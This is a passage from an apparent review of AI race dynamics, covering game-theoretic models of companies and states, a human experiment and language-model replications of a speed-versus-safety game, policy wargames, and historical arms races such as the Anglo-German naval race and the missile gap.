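A company that is ahead has more influence. If it stays at the threshold while its rival catches up, both are safe for a while. If it could do this for a year, it would avoid a disaster rate of 0.15 during that year but end it half a unit of capability behind where racing would have taken it. That would reduce the logarithm of its profit by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from then on. The company races because this loss is bigger than the benefit.

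If both companies slow down, the cost to each is smaller. Each loses 0.25 from its own slower progress but gains 0.15 from its rival's, for a net loss of 0.1. This difference produces two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.1 in the example, racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium based only on the companies' current positions keeps them pacing forever from a tie at the threshold.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, which is 0.25, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
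- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

In the middle region, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The companies could sustain pacing through a threat that both will race forever if either stops pacing. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that always races, so no outside authority has to punish a company that stops pacing.

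Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because companies give up less growth to stay safe. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.1, and a disaster rate of 0.15 would then rule out always racing. But if the danger increases steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the companies do.

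#### What pacing involves

Under the pacing strategy, one company may race while the other pauses. A company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but then pauses until either its rival or the safety threshold reaches it. Once the companies are level and at the threshold, they advance together with it.

In this strategy, the follower's sprint helps the two companies reach a tie, though it may look like a refusal to cooperate. If the follower slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer for joint pacing to begin and might decide to keep racing.

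Companies already far above the threshold may race even under the pacing strategy, because they would otherwise have to pause until safety caught up, losing growth while the danger continued. In the example with a disaster rate of 0.15, two equally advanced companies would accept a pause of up to about a year, which is long enough for safety to close a gap of half a year's full-speed development. If the gap were larger, both would prefer to keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

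#### Hidden internal models

AI companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it. During the delay, a rival cannot see the model, and the model produces neither profit nor danger.

A company that secretly stops pacing can therefore build a lead before its rival reacts. If the delay is one year and g is 0.5, the lead is half a year of full-speed development. The rival may start racing once it finds out, but it cannot close the gap, because both companies have the same top speed.

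With the same numbers as before, joint pacing can last at a disaster rate of 0.15 if the delay is no more than about 1.8 years. At 0.11, where pacing is only slightly more profitable than racing, it can last only if the delay is no more than about four months. Above the upper cutoff of 0.25, pacing is possible with any delay because the danger alone deters cheating. Joint racing remains an equilibrium in every case.

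Companies can shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator see their unreleased models and report on them. Openness therefore helps in this model, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors found that information about rivals increases danger. In their model, teams choose how careful to be only once, so learning that a rival is close can affect only that choice. Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep watching each other, and a company that is seen to cheat faces consequences.

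In *Racing to Ruin*, the two economists' earlier model, openness can make companies less willing to stop development early. A company that stops can never restart, so if it can quickly see whether its rival has stopped, it may wait for the rival to go first, since it loses little by waiting. With moderate trust between companies, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early. A larger improvement can restore it, because a rival that sees the stop will follow soon enough to make going first worthwhile.

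Trust here means confidence that the rival is rational, rather than determined to race no matter what. If trust is too low, both companies race until disaster strikes, even if both are rational.

### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies advancing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint profits, it takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%.

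The 18 months and the 75% are starting assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The companies go faster than they would under the common rule because each wants to win the prize and each counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds for the industry.

If the prize no longer depends on speed, the companies take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 12%, which removes 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If each company instead counts all the danger it adds but still competes for the prize, the chance falls to 33%, and the remaining 39% of the difference is due to the contest. The two estimates of the contest's share differ because each cause strengthens the other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take larger risks for the same prize.

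If the danger at any given speed stays the same for the industry as a whole, adding competitors makes each company race harder. In the model, two companies put 11% of their computing power into making AI more capable, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. If each new company instead adds its own danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases calculated.

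In one model, requiring every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety work from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The requirement helps less than it first seems because the companies respond to the lower danger by racing faster, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. A speed rule that applies to all companies and delays completion by no more than 12 months lowers the chance to 47%.

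If only one company follows such a rule, the benefit is much smaller, because its rivals slow down only partly. They might even speed up if the prize for winning is small compared with what every company keeps when there is no catastrophe.

### Two models of states

Models of states disagree about whether a large enough danger can stop a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that it cannot. Two states must decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and gets the prize V if the AGI is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a loss D. When the winner takes everything, the two states can expect

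Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10 and a disaster costs 100. A state prefers to lead if the prize is worth more than 20, but the leader can expect a gain only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the suicide region, where states deploy even though they expect a net loss. If the cost of disaster rises to 1,000, the region stretches from 20 to 1,020.

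The problem gets worse when a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own system a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, the state would expect to lose 40 by deploying first and 50 by letting its rival do so. That difference of 10 covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy first even if the prize were worth almost nothing. The worse it thinks a disaster would be, the stronger its motive to deploy first.

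Sharing the prize can reduce the pressure to take risks. In the original example, the suicide region disappears if the follower receives about 45% of the benefits from a safe AGI. Tan also proposes making the deploying state liable for damage, so that part of the loss falls on the leader alone and no longer cancels out.

#### A model in which pausing can pay

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically important work. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses adds no risk and can still win.

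Suppose the states are evenly matched, and that to each state a safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both race or both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time.

If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause once a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If its rival races, that threshold rises to about 8.9. Between the two thresholds, both states pausing and both states racing are stable outcomes, much like in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Above 8.9, each state does best to pause whatever the other does.

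Unequal states can have more trouble agreeing to pause. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader prefers to pause even if its rival races, but the trailing state prefers to race because it would rather accept some danger than almost certain defeat.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, also finds that the trailing state's behaviour depends on how hostile the rivals are. If they are only moderately hostile, the trailing state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

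#### Why they disagree

The disagreement depends mainly on whether one state's restraint reduces the total danger. In the moratorium model, if one of two evenly matched states pauses while the other races, the chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%, because the pausing state still wins 18% of the time and its wins are safe. That reduction is more valuable when a catastrophe would do more harm.

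If a pausing state had no chance of winning against a racing rival, the chance of catastrophe would be 15% whether the state paused or not. The expected harm from catastrophe would be the same either way, as it is in Tan's model, so the state would always do better to race.

The two models also differ in their assumptions about waiting. Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer the longer states work on it, so both could gain by waiting together. But in Tan's model, a state decides whether to deploy by comparing leading with following at the same moment, which assumes that its rival will deploy if it does not. Roussel and co-authors allow both states to pause. Assuming that the rival will deploy suits the last stage of a race, while allowing both to pause suits an earlier decision, when both can still choose to stop.

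Neither assumption is obviously right for the United States and China. A country that had stopped developing superintelligence could hardly be the first to build it, so the moratorium model makes more sense if pausing means continuing with much greater care. Tan's assumption that the follower gets almost nothing is also strong, since followers in today's AI market often do well. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model allows only one decision and two possible policies, and assumes that both states agree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

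### What the models can establish

A formal model can show that an argument about racing depends on a condition its supporters have not mentioned. Tan's model shows that the severity of a shared catastrophe need not stop a government from risking it if its rival would take the same risk anyway, although people sometimes argue that no government would risk something so bad. Fudenberg and Koh examine the argument that companies must race because each would lose by slowing down alone. They show that this loss can exist even when both companies would keep a joint agreement to slow down without being forced.

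The models cannot show whether their conditions hold in reality. In the worked example, companies race at a disaster rate of 0.05 a year and could either race or not at 0.15, but there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the rate. The 15% risk in the moratorium model is based on surveys of experts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* sets the strength of the contest so that companies race at the speed it assumes, so its results are not evidence that real competition is that strong.

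Some of the assumptions about behaviour are easier to check. Researchers have had people play race games, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), but the experimenters set the risks. A government or company deciding whether to slow down has to guess both how large the risk is and how its rival will respond.

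## Experiments and exercises in which players race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026) is one of the few studies in which people choose between speed and safety while racing a rival. The researchers recruited strangers online, paired them and asked each to run an imaginary company developing a new technology.

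In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so races should last nine rounds on average. The player who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

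In each round, the players also split 4 points in proportion to their progress in that round, and a Safe player lost 1 point for precautions. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A player earned 1.4 more points by choosing Unsafe than by choosing Safe, whatever the rival did.

At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum chance for the player's group, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20% chance of losing everything.

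### What the rules reward

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, the players can expect these earnings:

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 103 | 9 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 49 | 5 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 27 | 27 |

A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. That player earns 110.4 points but has a 6.7% chance of a setback, so the expected score is 103. Choosing Unsafe a second time would lower the expected score to 97, because half a step is already enough to win. The best plan against such a rival is therefore to choose Unsafe exactly once. But the rival can respond by choosing Unsafe too, and if the players keep matching each other, both can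 end up with a large chance of losing everything.

The incentives change with the maximum risk. At 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each, more than the 59 they would get from always choosing Safe, so Unsafe play in that group is not a failure to cooperate. At 90%, a player can do better by losing. If both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7 points. Against the same rival, a player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind, faces no setback and keeps 16.6 points.

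In the experiment, a setback harms only the player whose choices caused it, whereas in models of shared disaster a careless winner ruins everyone. The experiment therefore cannot show how much care people would take to protect others. Losers face no setback, so a player who is sure of losing risks nothing by choosing Unsafe and might do so just to collect the extra 1.4 points, not out of fear of falling behind.

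### What the players did

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment, and the main regressions use 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance, and neither held. They had expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six coin-flip gambles, to predict Unsafe play.

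From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. A winner who chose Unsafe at that rate throughout would face a setback risk of about 34% in one group and 50% in the other, so it is surprising that the difference had no visible effect on players' choices.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing those results, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which is significantly more in a simple comparison of averages. However, 69% of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality and allow for paired players influencing each other.

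#### Copying the opponent

The researchers chose the other analyses after seeing the data, which makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for a real one. The clearest finding from these analyses is that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. The coefficient of about 0.6 means that the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, the chance would rise to about 65%.

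Some of this may not be copying. If a player who likes Unsafe development provokes a cautious opponent into choosing it too, the first player's next Unsafe choice will look like copying, even though they would have made it anyway. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others, the coefficient is only 0.28, with a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Players probably responded to each other, but the size of the response is uncertain.

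Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the same data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and reproduced the main coefficients almost exactly. They also tried to predict each choice from both players' previous choices, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. Their predictions were right 54% of the time, averaged over Safe and Unsafe choices, compared with 50% for guessing, so a person's decision to choose Unsafe in a given round depended mostly on other factors.

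#### Does falling behind drive unsafe play?

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player with a one-step lead had about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe next (p = 0.048). That estimate comes from a regression that controls for each player's first choice in the race. Without that control, the effect is slightly smaller and the p-value is 0.113.

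The relationship also depends on the player's own last choice. After a player chooses Unsafe, the direction reverses in the same regression, and being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. In a simpler regression that does not separate these situations, players who were ahead were also slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though this result is not significant either.

The gap between players results from their earlier choices, so reckless players tend to be ahead. A better test would give randomly chosen players a head start and then compare the leaders with the followers. Until someone runs that test, the data better support the claim that players respond to a rival's Unsafe choices than the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

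The experiment also doesn't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Every participant had a rival, and Unsafe choices paid more in every round. A comparison group developing the technology alone, with the same payments and risks, would have shown how often players choose Unsafe without a rival.

### The evolutionary race game

The experiment grew out of a model that Han published in 2020 with Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts. In this model, developers tend to copy others who earn more, rather than working out the best strategy themselves, so profitable strategies spread.

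Suppose the final prize is much larger than anything a developer earns along the way, and Unsafe developers move s times as fast but lose everything with probability p. Two Unsafe developers finish sooner, so they earn s(1 − p) times as much per year as two Safe ones. Everyone is better off being Safe if

p > 1 − 1/s.

But an Unsafe developer who meets a Safe one takes the whole prize. When half of the developers are Safe and half are Unsafe, the Safe ones earn more only if

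p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With the experiment's speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all developers would gain from safety but Unsafe development tends to spread, so a rule requiring safety could help. Below 33%, developers as a group earn more by taking the risk, so the rule would make them worse off. The calculation leaves out harm to anyone else.

For the 2026 experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han built a version with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the opponent's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. When players are quick to copy success, this version predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%. Participants chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time at those risk levels.

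The researchers fitted the model more closely to the data by making players copy strategies almost at random. In the best-fitting version, a player who compares their strategy with one that earns 40 points more has only a 60% chance of switching to it, compared with 50% if the choice were random. The fit is therefore weak evidence about whether people race for the reasons in the model.

### Patent races and tournaments

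Earlier laboratory experiments on races mostly studied how much effort players made. In Daniel Zizzo's 2002 experiment, people competed in repeated patent races in which progress was uncertain and the lead could change. This design is useful for studying how fast players race, but the players could not speed up by accepting a growing risk of a setback.

In tournament experiments, players face something closer to a choice about risk. Suppose a player is two points behind with one round left, and both players can add one point for certain. If both do, the player behind loses. A gamble with a 20% chance of adding four points is worth less on average, but it gives that player a 20% chance of winning. The leader has no such reason to gamble.

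In 2010, Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka tested two-person contests in which players could gamble, and found that players mostly behaved as theory predicts. The players' choices depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two gambles tended to succeed or fail together. When they do, the leader can protect the lead by copying the follower's gamble, because a lucky result then helps both. Two AI companies that skip the same test to release similar models may be in that position, since whatever goes wrong for one is likely to go wrong for the other.

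Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero (2012) found a related pattern among professional weightlifters, who must announce the weight they will attempt. Competitors just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those further down took less. This suggests that a small gap encourages risk-taking more than a large one, which may be why a linear measure of the gap showed so little effect in the AI race experiment. Races of about nine rounds also give players few chances to fall far behind.

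In most of these contests, a player whose gamble fails loses only the prize. The contests are good evidence that people take more risk when they are slightly behind, but weaker evidence that they would do so if failure could ruin them or harm others.

### Language models as players

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, whose co-authors include Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same two-player game to seven language models, several of them small, cheap versions. Each model played against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was:

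| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| The three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's choices matched people's on average, but they hardly depended on its opponent's previous move, which was the best predictor of what people did. Some models responded to the maximum risk far more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10%, 72% of the time at 60% and 54% at 90%. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at 10% and almost never at 90%.

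Play varied more from person to person than it did between runs of most models. The researchers sorted all the races into 11 common patterns of play. People's races fell into all 11, while Claude Opus 5's fell into only two. A researcher who used one model to represent a population of companies would therefore miss most of the variety.

A single instruction to a model could also outweigh everything in the game. Telling a model that its company's executive was risk-seeking rather than risk-averse made it play Unsafe more often, by 51 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. People's willingness to take risks in the gambles was almost unrelated to how they played.

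#### Did the models understand the game?

Pham and colleagues tested whether a model could follow the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and looked up the payment for a single round without a mistake. But it was right only 22% of the time when updating the state of the race after a move, and 17% of the time when calculating expected earnings.

The audited model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model not among the seven compared. The result is a good reason to doubt that making legal moves means a model understands a game, but it cannot show which of the seven understood this one. A stronger model might understand the race easily and still play differently from people.

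Small changes in presentation also affected play. When the researchers showed Qwen the points, progress and risk that would follow from each choice, it chose Unsafe 61% of the time, up from 52%. They also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, varying which letter meant Safe, and told the model different background stories. The stories changed its choices only when P meant Safe.

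#### Races with more than two players

Two of the models, both from OpenAI, also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in those groups, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. These results do not show that either model takes less care when it has more rivals.

The payoffs also change with group size, which confounds the comparison. Each round still shares out only 4 points, and each Safe player still gives up 1. Two Safe players therefore earn 1 point each, four earn nothing and five lose 0.2 each. A model that became more reckless in a larger group could be reacting to the lower return on safety rather than to the number of rivals.

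In these larger groups, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, as the falling-behind account predicts. But when told to be risk-seeking, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because runs that take more risks move into the lead. The same problem makes the human data harder to interpret.

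### Role-play with experts and officials

Laboratory games give players two choices. Role-play exercises let people with relevant experience negotiate, spy, make threats or propose treaties, but it is much harder to tell what caused the outcome than in a laboratory game.

Intelligence Rising is the best-known exercise built around an AI race. Teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the US team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

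The players' decision to block exports is evidence of what such people might do under pressure. The moderator judged that the danger to Taiwan would then grow, so that outcome does not show what would follow in reality. Players then respond to the moderator's judgement as if it were fact, and by the end of a session it can be hard to separate their choices from the assumptions of the people running the game.

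Facilitators of the game have drawn lessons from 43 sessions held over four years. They report that teams often reach international agreements but struggle to make them last, and that good endings almost always require cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Because these lessons rest on facilitators' experience of many different sessions, they do not reliably show how often players race or cooperate. The game is also designed to teach people about race dynamics, so it puts players in a race whether or not they would have started one.

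Two sessions of another exercise, from the AI Futures Project, show how much the outcome can depend on the roles. In one, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, but it had much less leverage over the other players, and the AIs won easily. It would be most useful to learn from the players which government would want to stop, but the organisers had decided that in advance.

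#### RAND's exercises

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs shorter exercises about crises involving AGI. Girven, who works on them, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players each time. RAND has now run hundreds of simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. The 119 players in ten RAND sessions on AI-made viruses included senior government officials, according to *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

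*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), written after six exercise sessions, describes Two Moonshots, the scenario most relevant to racing. Participants act as senior US officials advising the president. They first receive intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

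Participants often wanted to help American companies go faster by investing in them and relaxing energy regulations. Some also saw an opportunity to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up the American effort or obstructing the Chinese one. Those more worried about safety, however, were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

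Participants also disagreed about whether the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to support aggressive measures, including some that would require bypassing normal government procedures. In arms-race terms, people who had received the same intelligence reached different conclusions because they weighed the benefits of winning and the harm of a disaster differently.

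The scenario fixes some of the other premises in advance. Participants receive intelligence reports that China is trying to win, and the 12-month deadline gives them little time to find out more, though they did question whether the technical claims behind that deadline were true. Everyone advises the American president, so nobody plays a Chinese leader who might slow down if the United States did. The exercise helps show how American officials might reason after such a report, but it provides almost no evidence about whether restraint would work.

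### From players to boards and cabinets

A company's board may race harder than the individuals in the online experiment because it is a group. In 2003, the psychologist Tim Wildschut and co-authors reviewed experiments with games in which each side can cooperate or compete, and found that groups generally competed more than individuals. But directors can talk to a rival, worry about the company's reputation and expect to meet the same competitors for years. The online players were anonymous, could not communicate and stood to win £2.

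Players in the experiment also saw after every round whether their opponent had been Safe or Unsafe. A board can see when a rival releases a model, but usually not which tests the rival skipped. If directors respond to rivals as the players did, they should respond most clearly in things they can observe, such as release dates and spending. Their response could still extend to safety if they assume, perhaps wrongly, that a fast competitor must have skipped safety work.

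The players also knew their exact risks, while a company's board has to estimate its own. A board deciding whether to shorten testing by a month might have credible estimates that differ tenfold, and could choose whichever suits its plans. These experiments did not test how people behave when they can argue about the risk.

As evidence about how cabinets would act, the role-play exercises have the advantage of using some of the right people, but those people face no consequences if their recommendations are wrong. They also had to choose between racing and an entente in a couple of hours, with no Chinese government to respond. A real cabinet could propose an entente first and wait for Beijing's reply.

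## Earlier arms races and investment races

Arms-race reasoning assumes that moving faster improves one's position. Before the First World War, Germany spent heavily to catch up with the British navy, but it fell short of its target and Britain became more hostile. Historians have good records of that race and some later ones, so they can compare what each side believed about its rival with what the rival was doing.

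### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a fleet with two large warships for every three in Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, thought a fleet that size would make war so risky for Britain that the British would have to treat Germany as an equal. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship worth two or three older ones. Germany responded by building three large ships of the new kind a year, and raised the rate to four in 1908.

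Britain took longer to react to Germany. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), fear of France and Russia drove British building until well after 1906. In December 1907 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, proposed slowing down and building only one dreadnought and one armoured cruiser in the next year's programme. After Germany's 1908 naval law, the Admiralty asked for at least six dreadnoughts. The government agreed to four, with four more if needed, and went on to build all eight.

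The numbers fit a late but strong British response. History Learning Site, a teaching resource, lists eight British and seven German dreadnought battleships for 1906 to 1909, then 21 British and ten German ones for 1910 to 1914. Including battlecruisers and unfinished ships, Britain had 45 in 1914 and Germany had 26. Germany's total was 58% of Britain's, below the 67% Tirpitz had wanted.

Part of the British alarm came from a mistake. Late in 1908, Britain's naval attaché in Berlin told London that the Germans had started one more battleship than they had announced. In fact, a shipbuilder had asked for a 1909 order early to avoid laying off workers in Danzig.

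Germany cut back on shipbuilding mainly because it ran short of money. Its national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908, and its parliament resisted new taxes, while Britain raised taxes to pay for its ships. Germany also had to maintain Europe's largest army, and from 1912 the growth of Russia's forces made army spending more urgent. The contest model predicts that a weaker competitor will cut back when its rival has a much bigger budget, but Tirpitz resisted for years, partly because he argued that Germany had already spent too much to stop.

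The case also casts doubt on the premise that a rival would not slow down if we did. Britain was planning to build less until Germany sped up, so German restraint in 1908 would probably have meant a smaller British fleet. It is hard to say how much smaller, because many historians of the Royal Navy now think that Britain's worldwide commitments shaped its building more than Germany did.

### The Manhattan Project

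The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War largely because scientists feared that Germany would get one first. They had good reason to, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, was working for the German government. But the Nuclear Museum writes that by the end of 1942 the Germans had decided a bomb was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never built an industrial programme, so the belief that Germany was racing to build a bomb was false for most of the Manhattan Project.

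General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos into Europe to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. By November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. The project continued anyway, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place that July.

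The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in December 1944 because Germany was no longer a nuclear threat. According to Makhijani, who interviewed other project scientists, Rotblat could not discuss his decision with colleagues once he had announced it. Those scientists recalled no discussion of targets among themselves until well into 1945. One said they did not know that officials had apparently rejected Germany as a first target by May 1943.

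The project had begun out of fear of one rival, but it continued after that fear was gone because by then it had other purposes. The United States was still fighting Japan, and it had spent close to $2 billion. Rotblat later recalled Groves saying in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union.

Governments can also underestimate their rivals, so they cannot safely assume that a rival is behind. Houghton, who studied American atomic intelligence, notes that experts thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, almost four years sooner. A government that in 1942 saw even a one-in-ten chance of a German bomb could reasonably have started its own project, but that argument is a much weaker reason for continuing after November 1944.

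### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 made this easy to believe, and so did the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American estimates rose quickly:

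| Date and source | Estimated Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957, US intelligence | Up to 10 by mid-1959 |
| August 1958, US intelligence | 100 in 1960, perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| 1959, newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop | 1,500 by 1963 |
| January 1960, US Air Force | More than 800 by 1963 |
| September 1961, US intelligence | No more than 25 |

Satellite photographs eventually showed that the Soviet Union had about ten operational missiles, compared with 57 American ones, and some later counts put the Soviet figure as low as four. The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could build rather than what the Soviet government intended to build. The first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, could take 20 hours to prepare for launch and was an easy target for bombers, so the Soviet Union chose to wait for better missiles.

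John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap in his 1960 presidential campaign, and the Air Force, whose estimates were among the highest, stood to get more missiles if people believed in it. President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that cast doubt on the gap, but he did not publish them because the flights were secret, which helped the false belief persist.

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no missile gap, or that if there was one, it favoured the United States. The administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara explained in 1967 that it had been hedging against what the Soviet Union might build, and that with better information the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. President Johnson said that year that "we were building things we didn't need to build."

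By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Some people regard this as proof that the American build-up was a wise hedge, while others think it helped provoke the Soviet build-up. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1974 that the CIA had first overestimated Soviet missiles and then underestimated them for years, making both errors within about a decade.

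*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) argues that several such claims, including that of a US–China AI race, deserve more scrutiny, though it accepts that China and Russia are real threats.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In one important case, the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after the United States stopped. President Nixon ended the American programme on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. When the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in April 1972, its leaders had already decided to build a much larger programme using the new techniques of genetic engineering.

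Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the Soviet bioweapons program, many of them disguised as parts of the drug industry. The West did not learn the program's full scale until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

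Suspicion of the United States was one cause of the Soviet biological weapons program. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that Soviet intelligence officers told weapons scientists that the Americans were still secretly developing biological weapons. When Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, their leader complained that the visit was superficial.

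The United States had encouraged this suspicion by running a deception campaign in the late 1960s that implied it had a secret biological programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

Some people also used rivalry to get funding for other goals. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to help it catch up. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he had little interest in weapons but knew the Communist Party would pay for them. He reportedly said that nobody would support ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though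 the story may be apocryphal.

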